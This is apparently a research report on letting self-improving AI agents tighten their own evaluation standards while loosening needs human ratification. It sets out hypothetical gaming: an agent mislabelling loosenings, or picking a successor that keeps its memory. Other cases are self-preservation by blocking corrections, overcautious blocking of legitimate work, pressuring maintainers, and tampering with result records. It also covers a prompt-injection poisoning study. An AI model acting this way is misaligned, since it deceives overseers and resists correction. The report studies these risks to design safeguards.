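| Remove test 41 | Needs a human | Takes effect |
| Lower the minimum from 8 to 7 | Needs a human | Takes effect |
| Lower the minimum from 7 to 6 | Needs a human | Needs a human |

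Both rules keep the pass set inside A(R) until a human approves something else. The step-relative rule relies on a chain of comparisons, so the earlier proof needed induction. Under the baseline-relative rule, the guarantee follows directly from the latest comparison.

This makes the baseline-relative rule more robust to mistakes. Suppose again that 1% of the changes a checker clears are really loosenings. Under the step-relative rule, a mistake can persist because the checker compares every later proposal with a standard that already contains it. After 100 changes, the chance that at least one was a loosening is about 63%. Under the baseline-relative rule, there is only a 1% chance that today's standard lies outside A(R), because only a mistake in the latest check could put it there.

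Under the baseline-relative rule, the agent can remove a faulty test it added or replace it with a corrected version. The replacement is a mixed change relative to the current standard, but everything that passes the new standard would also have passed R.

The drawback is that the agent can undo useful tightenings. Suppose test 41 catches patches that expose users' passwords, and a month later the agent's own patches keep failing it. The agent gains by deleting the test, and under the baseline-relative rule no human has to see the deletion. Soni writes that under monotone tightening an unattended system "can only converge toward caution". That is true under the step-relative rule, but under the baseline-relative rule the system can return to R at any time. A human can prevent this by ratifying the stricter standard, but only if someone notices that the test is worth keeping. The ratified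 standard then becomes R, and the agent can no longer drop the password test without approval.

*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) uses the starting policy as the baseline for judging changes to a coding agent's permissions. The paper treats a policy as a collection of rules. A user's replies to permission prompts can update those rules, and a filter decides which updates to apply. The filter is safe exactly when every policy the system can reach still refuses everything the starting policy refused. Restrictions added later can be removed, provided the original refusals remain.

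The same paper models records of who wrote each rule, or at least of which rules belong to the operator. A project could use such records to apply the baseline-relative rule by labeling each test with its author. The agent could then delete or rewrite tests it added, but not those a human ratified. Nobody would have to compare two whole standards, as long as the standard is a list of separate checks and an output must pass all of them.

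### The agent's own description

The rule can't rely on the agent's description of its own edit, even though the agent usually knows what the edit is meant to do. The label determines whether a human reviews the change, so an agent that benefits from a looser standard also benefits from calling a loosening a tightening. In earlier examples, deleting failing tests was labelled "remove flaky tests", and disabling a detector was described as a move to structured logs.

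An honest agent can also mislabel a change. In the example with correctness and clarity, "raise the pass mark to 7.5" accurately describes part of the edit, but the agent may not have noticed the three pairs of ratings that used to fail and now pass.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system for improving prompts in which one model diagnoses failures and another writes the edits. The roles are separate because a single model may invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it would have made anyway.

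### Orderings over a restricted rule language

Soni's pipeline can tell whether an edit tightens or loosens a policy by ordering policies by strictness, because an edit can change only thresholds and blocked categories. If designers record which direction is stricter for each threshold, a program can compare two policies item by item. The new policy is tighter if every threshold is at least as strict as before and no blocked category has been removed. If one threshold becomes stricter and another more lenient, neither policy is tighter than the other, and the change goes to a human.

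Richer policy languages can still have an ordering. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes policies for agents that act in the physical world. It builds these policies from seven operators and proposes to order policy updates by them. An action can go ahead only if all of a policy's guards hold and none of its deny conditions match. The operators include tests for whether a value equals another, whether it belongs to a list, and whether a reading is recent enough. If a guard requires a sensor reading from the last 60 seconds, shortening the limit to 30 seconds tightens the policy.

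The same kind of change has opposite effects in a guard and a deny condition. Removing a location from a guard's list of permitted locations tightens the standard, but removing one from a deny condition's list of forbidden locations loosens it. A program can handle this if it can distinguish guards from deny conditions. It also needs a fixed rule for missing information. In this language, a guard fails if the value it refers to is missing, so an agent with no location can't satisfy "the location is not the loading bay".

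Comparing standards item by item can send an edit to human review even when it doesn't loosen the standard. If tests 12 and 13 check the same thing, deleting test 12 leaves the pass set unchanged, but the edit still goes to a human because a test is missing from the new list. This kind of error adds an unnecessary review but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) can often do better. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) compares two versions of a policy for access to cloud services. It translates each version into a formula that is true of exactly the requests that the version allows, then asks the solver for a request that one version allows and the other doesn't. Applied to evaluation standards, the two queries sort every change:

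| Can anything pass only the new standard? | Can anything pass only the old standard? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass set unchanged |
| No | Yes | Tightening |
| Yes | No | Loosening |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed |

The ratification rule needs only the first query. When the answer is yes, the solver also produces an example. For the change of weights, it might return a patch with ratings of 9 and 4, and a maintainer could then decide whether such patches should pass. The paper contrasts this with asking a language model to describe what a policy allows, which gives an imprecise answer.

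Nguyen and colleagues' guardrail could support such comparisons. It describes each action by fields such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data, with values from a fixed vocabulary. A program can therefore determine whether two rules ever apply to the same action, and the guardrail rejects any set of rules in which an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule overlap. When the researchers removed these checks and applied the language model's edits directly, the guardrail's final F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by 0.13. However, they treat loosening and tightening edits the same. Their search gives equal weight to dangerous actions that the guardrail allows and harmless ones that it refuses, and either kind of edit can take effect without human involvement.

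All these comparisons apply to a description of the world, which may be wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, a language model fills in some of the fields, and the guarantees begin only after that step. *Agenra* gives the example of a tool that performed more operations than its registration listed. The monitor permitted an undeclared deletion because the registration didn't include it. The solver's answer would follow correctly from the registration but be wrong about the actual tool.

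### Why no program can compare arbitrary standards

Many evaluation standards contain ordinary code, since a test is a program. If a standard can contain arbitrary code, no program can determine in every case whether a change tightens it. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result about whether an update improves an agent, and their argument also applies here.

Suppose there were a program D that always finished and always classified a change correctly. Let S be the standard in force and b a patch that S rejects. The agent proposes a standard Q that begins by running D on the change from S to Q:

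- If D classifies the change as a tightening, Q accepts b as well as everything that S accepts.
- If D classifies the change as a loosening, Q accepts exactly what S accepts.

In the first case, Q admits a patch that used to fail, so the change is a loosening. In the second case, the pass set stays the same, so the change counts as a tightening. D is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. Q can refer to its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard theorem about computation.

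Moser and colleagues describe this kind of proposal as "good if rejected" and "bad if accepted". They also consider two ways around their result. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. Hiding the checker's code may stop a particular agent from building such a proposal, but the proposal still exists, and an agent that observes enough of the checker's decisions may learn to predict them.

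It helps to write the standard in the kind of rule language described above, in which it can't run other programs. It also helps to limit what the comparison has to cover. If acceptance depends only on two whole-number ratings, a program can try all 121 pairs. For code, Moser and colleagues get definite answers by considering finitely many proposals and giving each a time limit, though the answers cover only behaviour within that limit. A proposal that runs the checker inside itself fails to finish in time, because the checker has to simulate proposals right up to the limit and so takes longer than the limit allows.

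The ratification rule also works with a checker that can't always tell whether a change loosens the standard. The agent could submit a proof that the change lets nothing new pass, and a simple program could verify the proof. Without a valid proof, the change goes to a human. Moser and colleagues point out that a gate based on proofs never accepts a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones. That is a serious loss for a fully automatic system, but under the ratification rule, a tightening that the agent can't prove is only delayed until someone reviews it. Adding a separate test needs almost no proof, since all the old checks remain.

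### Replaying stored cases

A project that can't compare two standards directly can run both on its stored outputs. If a stored patch fails the old standard and passes the new one, the change is a loosening. If none does, the change may still be a loosening.

A clean replay is more reassuring when it covers more cases and more varied ones. In the weighted-score example, three of the 121 pairs of ratings newly pass. If all pairs were equally likely, there would be about a 28% chance that 50 stored patches included none of the three, and less than a 1% chance with 200 patches. Real patches are not spread evenly across the pairs, and an agent that knows which patches are in the archive can look for a loosening that none of them reveals.

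Small collections of cases can mislead even without such an agent. Wahi tuned a language model's scoring instructions on 15 directories of code until its ratings matched human ratings exactly in 80% of cases. On the full set of 54 directories, the same instructions matched the reference ratings in only 52%.

Replay is still valuable for finding side effects. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, replay rejected 211 new rules for doing damage elsewhere. A check of only whether each rule fixed its target would have let them all in. Similarly, the stored cases for a standard should include outputs that a good standard must reject, not just the cases that prompted the edit. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping routine checks light and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. For a standard, that could mean replaying the whole archive every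 month.

Soni's use of both an ordering and replay seems sensible, because an ordering can show that nothing new will pass but can't show how much good work will now fail.

### Criteria in plain language

Loosening is hardest to detect in rubrics written in ordinary language. A criterion such as "the code should be robust" has no definite set of passing outputs until an evaluator applies it, and two evaluators may apply it differently. Comparing two wordings therefore means comparing how a particular evaluator applies each.

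Wahi gives an extreme example. A language model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model then produced text without ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every quality. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the model's real ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the placeholder as the best rubric, and a human audit caught the mistake.

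If the project had used these ratings to accept code, emptying the rubric would have meant that everything passed with a pass mark of 3 and nothing passed with a pass mark of 4. The same deletion could have loosened the standard as far as possible or tightened it as far as possible, and neither the old nor the new rubric contained the information needed to tell which.

Wahi also tried to improve the model's ratings deliberately, over six rounds:

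| Round | Instructions | Exact matches, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

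The changes to the rubric's content in rounds 2 to 5 brought no lasting improvement. The gain came in round 6, when Wahi left the rubric's wording alone and changed only the order of the answer. The evidence is limited. The 28 matches were only three more than at the start, and humans rated just 15 of the 54 directories, while a model that Wahi had tuned to human ratings rated the rest. The experiment also measured agreement, not strictness. But it suggests that a reviewer who only reads the two versions of a rubric could miss the effect of a change, because an instruction to be stricter may not have the effect its wording implies, and an edit with no apparent bearing on strictness can change the ratings.

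Some systems that revise their own rubrics routinely relax them. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to judge how well agents follow stored procedures. A language model proposes small edits to the rubrics, choosing from 13 named operations that include "tighten_condition", "relax_condition" and "delete_criterion". It can't change the scoring weights or the list of key steps. Because the same model picks the operation's name, the name can't be trusted to show whether an edit needs ratification.

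Every edit goes through the same automatic gate, whatever it is called. The gate compares the old and new rubrics on records (usually five) of earlier work that the proposing model hasn't seen. An edit fails if it introduces certain serious faults, such as giving credit for a step without evidence that the agent performed it. It must also improve a measure of the rubric's quality by a set margin. A relaxation that passes takes effect without human approval.

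Zhu and colleagues report that, on 50 test cases, the final rubrics supported the same decision as a human-made reference 96% of the time, up from 82% for the initial ones. But the comparison covers all the edits together, so many helpful additions could mask a few harmful relaxations. Five records are also a small sample for detecting a loosening that affects only unusual work.

Fan and Yoon take a stricter approach. They let a model clarify a criterion but tell it not to add a requirement or weaken one that an answer has failed to meet. Their system uses a baseline-relative check, comparing each revision with the initial rubric rather than the latest version. A revision must improve agreement with reference judgements on 20 held-out cases by more than 0.02, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement has not changed. Edits that relax the requirement are supposed to fail this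 review, and the system has no human to send them to.

Rewording a criterion can change which answers pass, even when the requirement is meant to stay the same. In one of their examples, an answer that merely mentions regional differences may get credit under a criterion that says it "considers the patient's location". Rewording the criterion to "asks for the patient's location" is meant only as a clarification, but that answer should now fail, so the change tightens the standard in practice. A clarification could also loosen the standard, if the old wording had led the evaluator to reject good answers.

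How an evaluator applies a standard can matter more than how the standard is worded. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on some criterion and had a model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. A model that reviews edits to a rubric could have a similar weakness. In Fan and Yoon's system, GPT-5.4-mini proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference judgements, in separate calls.

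Wahi handles unreliable model judgements by letting a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, but never the reverse. Applied to the ratification rule, this would let a model flag a supposed tightening as suspicious, but not clear an edit that a mechanical check can't classify. The agent could still add a new criterion without ratification, as long as the evaluator judges it in a separate call and the answer must meet both it and all the old criteria. A human would have to ratify any rewording of an existing criterion.

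That policy could create a lot of work for reviewers. On one set of medical conversations, Fan and Yoon's system revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria at least once. No reviewer could carefully compare thousands of rewordings, so a project that wants careful human ratification would have to keep most of its criteria fixed, or write the important ones in a form that a program can compare.

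## How an agent could exploit the freedom to tighten

The agent may replace the standard S with one that accepts only x, where x is any output S accepts. No human has to approve this change, because {x} lies inside A(S). The agent may also adopt a standard that accepts nothing, which would stop all output.

Neither power breaks the guarantee that nothing outside A(R) passes. But a maintainer who ratifies R agrees only that every output in A(R) is good enough, not that it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

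The power to choose between outputs adds little for an agent that writes its own patches, because it already decides which patch to submit. This power matters more when the outputs come from elsewhere, or when someone else would have chosen between them. The power to stop output is also partly redundant, since an agent can often decline a task. However, a refusal is easy to notice, and an agent that sets a standard nobody's work can meet may instead appear rigorous.

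As shown earlier, an agent that earns reward only when its own output passes cannot gain from tightening the standard. To exploit the freedom to tighten, it needs some other interest, such as a stake in which successor replaces it. An outsider can also exploit that freedom through an agent without such an interest.

### Choosing a successor

Suppose a project replaces its coding agent every few months. The ratified standard requires a successor to score at least 90% on a set of benchmark tasks. A search process produces ten candidates, all ten pass, and the project plans to install the one with the highest score. The current agent favours candidate G, which keeps the current agent's memory module, where it stores notes on past work. The current agent adds a requirement that a successor must answer questions about last month's work without consulting the project's records, which only G can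 do.

| Candidate | Benchmark score | Keeps the memory module | Passes the ratified standard | Passes the new standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 97% | No | Yes | No |
| G | 91% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other eight | 90% to 96% | No | Yes | No |

The change lets nothing new pass, so it is a tightening and takes effect at once. The project installs G instead of C and gives up six points of benchmark performance. It also keeps a component that its maintainers might have wanted to replace.

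A requirement that fits one candidate so neatly might attract attention, but the agent could get the same result with several ordinary ones. Suppose G meets every item on a list of plausible requirements, while each of the nine rivals has an even chance of meeting each item, independently of the others. After m requirements, the expected number of surviving rivals is 9/2ᵐ. With five requirements, the chance that G is the only candidate left is

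> (1 − 1/2⁵)⁹ ≈ 0.75.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates two questions that the successor example conflates. The first is whether a new system can do anything acceptable that the old one could not, which a containment proof can settle. The second is whether a proposed successor is really better, which a containment proof doesn't show. That requires its own evidence, such as fresh comparisons and an allowance for differences between the test and real use.

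People sometimes choose criteria to suit a candidate. In *Constructed Criteria*, a hiring study by the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen, participants favored men for stereotypically male jobs and women for stereotypically female ones. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, even though they did not rate the two sexes as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

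Some experiments suggest that language models could have a motive to do something similar. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal. The statements contained no preferences or intentions. They then told each model that a second deployment could inherit only three of its five attributes. Models trained to identify with their weights ranked the exact weights first 74 percentage points more often than untrained models did, and models trained to identify with their goal ranked the goal first 46 points more often. When given control over a successor, models that identified with something that can exist in several copies tended to build the successor as their own continuation. The models were responding to hypothetical scenarios and did not edit any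 standards.

An AI evaluator may also have preferences that its standard does not mention. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compares applications that eleven models wrote for the same candidates, and finds that evaluators consistently rank some models' applications above others', regardless of the candidate's quality. An evaluator could turn such a preference into a requirement without intending to cheat.

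In the successor example, the timing would be the main warning sign, because the requirement appeared after the agent knew the candidates. The hiring study suggests that the project could fix the standard for each round before anyone knows the candidates, and apply later tightenings only from the next round. If the agent then finds a serious flaw in a candidate, it can report the flaw and a human can decide what to do. Fixing the standard early would not stop an agent that helps to produce the candidates, since it could plan the requirement in advance. There appears to be no reported case of an agent tightening a standard to choose its successor, so the danger is hypothetical for now.

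### Blocking unwelcome work

Suppose the coding agent would rather not move the project to a new database. It adds a test that requires any patch touching the database to run in under a millisecond, which no migration can do. Every migration patch now fails, whoever writes it.

Even an agent that cares only about its acceptance rate might gain from tightening its standard. Suppose it gets 100 tasks a month. Of these, 80 are routine, and 90% of those patches pass. The other 20 are migrations, and 30% of those pass, so its overall rate is 78%. If the agent tightens the standard for migrations until none pass, and the project therefore stops assigning them, the rate rises to 90%.

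More seriously, the agent could tighten the standard to block changes to itself. If the same standard judges those changes, the agent could require every new version to give identical answers on all recorded tasks, which would rule out most corrections. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that resist changes to their reward function, and such agents would have a reason to do this. In Hao and Ho's experiment, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Models trained to identify with their preferences rejected a proposal to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than untrained models did.

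An observer would see the agent's acceptance rate fall sharply for one kind of work and hold steady for others. A high rejection rate alone is weak evidence of a motive. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 self-improvement runs with six models. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet rejected 72% and 68% of their own drafts, but no model developed values oriented towards deception, manipulation or harm.

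The observer also has to find out which part of the system is blocking the work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a breakdown for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. A separate classifier stopped 17.4% of the requests, and the model refused another 6.2%. Someone who saw only the combined rate would probably blame the model for refusals that mostly came from the classifier.

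To catch a blocking test, the project can keep examples of good work of each kind and require them to keep passing. Three old migrations that the maintainers accepted would expose the one-millisecond test immediately. The overall acceptance rate might not reveal it, because migrations are a small share of the work. As with successors, the concern about deliberate blocking is based on incentives and hypothetical choices rather than on an agent caught doing it.

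### Tightening until humans give way

An agent could also tighten the standard to win approval for a later loosening. Suppose it adds 30 tests over two months, and the share of patches that pass falls from 60% to 5%. With a release due, it proposes a "simplified" standard that removes the 30 tests, deletes test 12 and lowers the reviewer minimum from 7 to 6. A maintainer who compares the proposal with the standard in force sees a way to get more patches accepted. Compared with R, however, the proposal deletes a test and lowers the reviewer minimum, and the same maintainer might have refused those changes in an ordinary week.

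The ratification rule works as written here, because a human approved the loosening, but the agent has changed the alternative that the human compares it with. Salespeople and fundraisers use a related tactic called door-in-the-face, asking first for something too large and then for something smaller. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* studies the tactic's effect on models, so it is not evidence of how a maintainer would react.

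The maintainers can remove most of the agent's leverage by restoring R first. They can decide this quickly because they have already approved R, and it lets patches through again. They can then consider test 12 and the lower minimum as separate requests, without the pressure of a stalled release. Under the baseline-relative rule, the agent could return to R without asking, so a stall would never be a good reason to approve anything more lenient than R.

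The warning sign is an agent that tightens its standard several times and then makes one large request that mixes repairs with new concessions. An honest agent that had added too many tests could do the same, and splitting the repairs from the concessions works in either case. No agent appears to have tried this deliberately.

### Evidence planted by an outsider

Noor and Jiang (2026) show in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that an outsider can provoke over-tightening. They studied SED, a system that learns security rules from experience. After each task, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a rule to prevent it and applies that rule to later tasks.

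Noor and Jiang planted a single episode in which hidden text led the agent to take an action its user had not requested. SED correctly identified the harm, but the rule it wrote often also covered legitimate requests for the same kind of action. Without the planted episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests of that kind across ten runs. With it, the agent completed 18 and wrongly refused at least one in every run. In a second set of ten runs, it completed 52%.

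The security results showed no problem. The original attack failed in all 60 later attempts, and performance on unrelated tasks did not change. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, including forged evidence meant to mislead its judge, and all five failed. They could make the defence too strict but found no way to make it too lenient. The overly broad rule only added refusals, so the ratification rule, if applied to permissions, would have let it take effect without human approval.

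The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden text. Noor and Jiang also screened DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, which ignored the text, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Where the attack worked, success on legitimate requests recovered only to around 60–65% as harmless tasks accumulated, and the researchers never saw SED delete the rule.

Two remedies have been tested, both of which act before a rule takes effect. One gives the model that writes the rules a matching example of legitimate behaviour. The other is a gate that checks whether a new rule exempts authorised requests, tries the rule on eight legitimate requests, and sends it back to be narrowed if it is too broad.

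| Share of legitimate requests completed | First agent (Nemotron) | Second agent (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|
| After the planted episode | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |
| Without the planted episode | 100% | 100% |

Neither remedy was better for both agents, and neither restored full performance. Some failures remained even when the rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously. Still, checks like these fit easily with the ratification rule, because even a narrowed new rule only adds refusals to the policy in force. The system can therefore correct the new rule before adoption without asking a human.

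### Strictness by mistake

SED also wrote needlessly restrictive rules when no attacker was involved. Its judge sometimes classified harmless actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened, but other work shows that overly strict evaluators are common.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. Across 222 tasks, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model overall, accepted 67% of valid solutions.

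In four further sets of checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checkers in each set accepted no solution at all, and these caused about 95% of the wrongful rejections. In one banking task, the checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup, so the checker failed all nine valid solutions. Agents therefore already produce empty pass sets by accident.

Human-written tests have similar faults. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. One test imported a helper function that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution without that function would fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) draws on another audit, in which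 75 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were repaired because their tests were too narrow.

This kind of error is easy to mistake for poor work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 wrongly rejected work and two wrongly accepted it. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model.

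Making a judge stricter can prevent some wrongful acceptances while causing many more wrongful rejections. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) measures the errors of several rubric-based verifiers against human judgements. When one verifier, Archipelago, ran on GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly accepted about 27 fewer criteria in each grading pass but wrongly rejected about 238 more. Another, Gandalf, made 78 fewer wrongful acceptances and 44 more wrongful rejections after the same switch.

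Repairs to a standard can also go wrong when nobody checks that the problem is real. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that searches for loopholes in rubrics. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and another confirms that the answer is bad. The system then revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if the bad answer scores lower and a reviewing model approves. In a variant, the system revised the rubric based on a model's description of possible flaws, without a concrete bad answer.

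Yang and colleagues measured how often each rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score:

| Rubric | Average over nine test sets | Chat-Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without repairs | 70.11% | 74.67% |
| Repaired for unverified flaws | 71.69% | 69.08% |
| Repaired for confirmed flaws | 77.09% | 78.73% |

On Chat-Hard, which tests for subtle departures from instructions, the unverified repairs made the rubric worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that such repairs can penalise valid responses. This is plausible, but they did not count the valid responses that lost credit.

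A demanding standard can also shift effort towards whatever it measures. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics from ChasingTail, another method of refining criteria. Its win rate against a reference model rose from 27.7% to 40.0%. With a correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

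Models also refuse legitimate requests by mistake. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* finds refusal rates below 3% on older collections of harmless prompts, but between 15% and 45% on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused these prompts more often (57.9%) than the borderline ones (51.9%), even though the borderline prompts were riskier.

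In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue for strict judges because their mistakes are easier to recover from. They reason that passing a failed run may lead to shipping a broken agent, while failing a successful one usually requires only a retry. This is true when another attempt has a fair chance of passing. But retrying does not help if the checker rejects everything, and an excluded candidate may not get a second attempt.

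Reviewers often can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent tightened its standard by mistake or to gain an advantage. In the successor example, an honest agent might also believe that knowledge of last month's work was essential. So it makes sense to judge limits on tightening by how much harm they prevent in either case, without having to establish the agent's motive.

### Limits on tightening

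**A minimum acceptance rate.** The project keeps a collection of work it knows to be good, and blocks any tightening that would reject more than, say, 10% of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested a simpler version. They had language models write tests for short programming problems, then discarded every set that rejected a solution known to be correct. The tests rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions before this step, and the surviving sets rejected at most 5%.

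Only 5% to 39% of the sets survived, depending on the model. Many of the others could be saved, because the model had chosen useful inputs but worked out the wrong answers for them. Replacing the wrong answers with those of a correct program raised one model's share of usable sets from 21% to 69%. This fix requires a correct program, which a project may not have for new work.

Testing with one valid solution would also have exposed every checker in VerifierBench that rejected everything, but it cannot show that other valid solutions pass. Yin and colleagues examined eight checkers that had accepted the agent's own sample solutions but wrongly rejected 47 other valid ones, because the samples avoided the faulty requirement. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem, in which the surviving tests wrongly rejected 6.4% of correct solutions from a different family of models, instead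 of 1.0%.

An agent that has seen the collection of known good work can also defeat the check by tightening the standard to accept only that collection and the output the agent favours. This tightening is permitted, and the new standard still accepts every example in the collection. The project therefore needs examples that the agent has not seen, and should replace them regularly.

**A cap before review.** The same calculation can cover work that is currently awaiting a decision. Let P be a pool of outputs that R accepts. The agent may tighten without review only while

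> |A(S′) ∩ P| ≥ (1 − β) × |P|,

where β is the largest share it may exclude. The comparison has to be with R, because small exclusions would otherwise add up without limit. Marín and Chaudhary's limits on their automatic controller apply the same idea to thresholds.

With ten successors and β set at 20%, the agent cannot exclude every candidate except G, but it can still exclude two. If G ranked third, excluding the top two would make G win. For a choice already under way, β should therefore be zero, which amounts to fixing the standard in advance. The cap also changes the original rule, because a large enough tightening now needs human ratification too.

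A test that expires after 30 days limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices. Removing a test normally counts as a loosening, but the agent can write the expiry date into the test when it adds it. The new standard then never accepts anything the old one would reject, even after the test expires, so the whole arrangement is a tightening from the start.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system whose criteria can be suspended, restored or retired. RuHarness screens out new criteria that flag successes and failures alike. The rest start on probation, become active if they prove informative, go dormant when the fault they detect stops appearing, and can return if it recurs. The system retires criteria that stay uninformative. RuHarness had the highest average score on unseen tasks among the methods its designers compared, though that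 result does not isolate the effect of retiring criteria. The criteria only guide which changes the system tries. It uses a separate set of tasks to decide which changes to keep, so a bad criterion has less power to block good work than it would in an evaluation standard.

Expiry would do nothing about the choice of successor, which might be made within a day. It would also remove useful tests, such as the one for exposed passwords, unless a human made them permanent in time.

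The agent could be free to tighten the standard but required to tell a maintainer each time. This takes much less effort than approval, but the maintainer has to notice what is missing. Chen, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to find them. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. People may do better, but a notice that only quotes the new requirement makes omissions unnecessarily hard to spot.

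The replay described earlier can also list what newly fails. For the successor example, the notice would show that the edit excludes nine of ten candidates, including the highest-scoring one. The maintainer also needs time to react before the project installs G. Delaying the installation is safer than delaying the tightening, because some tightenings are urgently needed to stop dangerous work.

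## Tampering that the rule does not cover

An agent can raise its score without changing its standard. The ratification rule compares one standard with the next, so it doesn't apply when the agent changes how its work is run, scored or recorded. Suppose the coding agent keeps all 40 tests and the reviewer minimum of 7, but edits the program that saves the results so that every patch appears to pass. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve that edit, because the standard hasn't changed.

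### Reward function, feedback and input

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into three types, according to what the agent interferes with:

- **The reward function**, which turns results into a score. The rule covers this partly. It applies if the coding agent lowers the reviewer minimum, but not if the agent changes the program that enforces the minimum.
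- **The feedback** that people give to train or correct the reward function. If human ratings train the model that reviews patches, the agent could influence the raters. The rule doesn't cover this, and it adds another human decision that an agent could try to influence.
- **The input** that the reward function receives. A self-driving car might find a bug in its satellite navigation that makes it appear to have arrived. The rule doesn't cover this either, because the criteria for arrival stay the same.

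The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its checker's markers was tampering with the input in this sense.

Everitt and colleagues propose a separate remedy for each of the three types. Current-reward-function agents address the first. For the second, a designer can build an agent that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed goal in the user's mind. Such an agent benefits from more informative feedback rather than more flattering feedback, though it may learn the wrong goal if it poorly models how feedback relates to what the user wants. For the third, the reward can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so an agent that covers its own camera receives no reward afterwards.

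The history-based remedy fails if the agent can also replace the reward function, since the old function can't penalise anything once a new one is in force. The ratification rule could support the remedy by preventing the agent from adopting a more lenient replacement.

### Where tampering happens in a self-improvement loop

Wang and colleagues classify harness tampering in more detail. For each suspect edit, they record which function of the harness it affects (its functional role) and which condition it breaks (its obligation). They do not discuss the ratification rule, so the last column in each table below shows how this report would apply the rule to their categories, assuming every comparison between standards is correct.

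| Role | What it does | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Loads, configures and runs a variant of the agent | No |
| Evaluation | Turns the results into scores or judgements | Partly: looser criteria, but not changes to the code or model that applies them |
| Selection | Decides which variants to keep, reject or promote | Partly: looser acceptance thresholds, but not the choice of which variants to compare |
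| Recording | Stores versions, results and decisions | No |
| Propagation | Supplies variants, records and memory to later iterations | No |

| Obligation | The condition that must hold | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it | Partly: the removal of a useful check, but not gaps that the ratified standard already had |
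| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it describes | No |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the procedure that governs it | Partly: the ratification procedure, but no other |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within their permitted limits | Partly: the authority to loosen the standard, but not access to hidden test answers |
| Integrity of protected objects | A protected object keeps its required contents | Partly: the standard, but not the evaluator's code or the test data |
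| Provenance | Each item carries the correct source, run and version | No |
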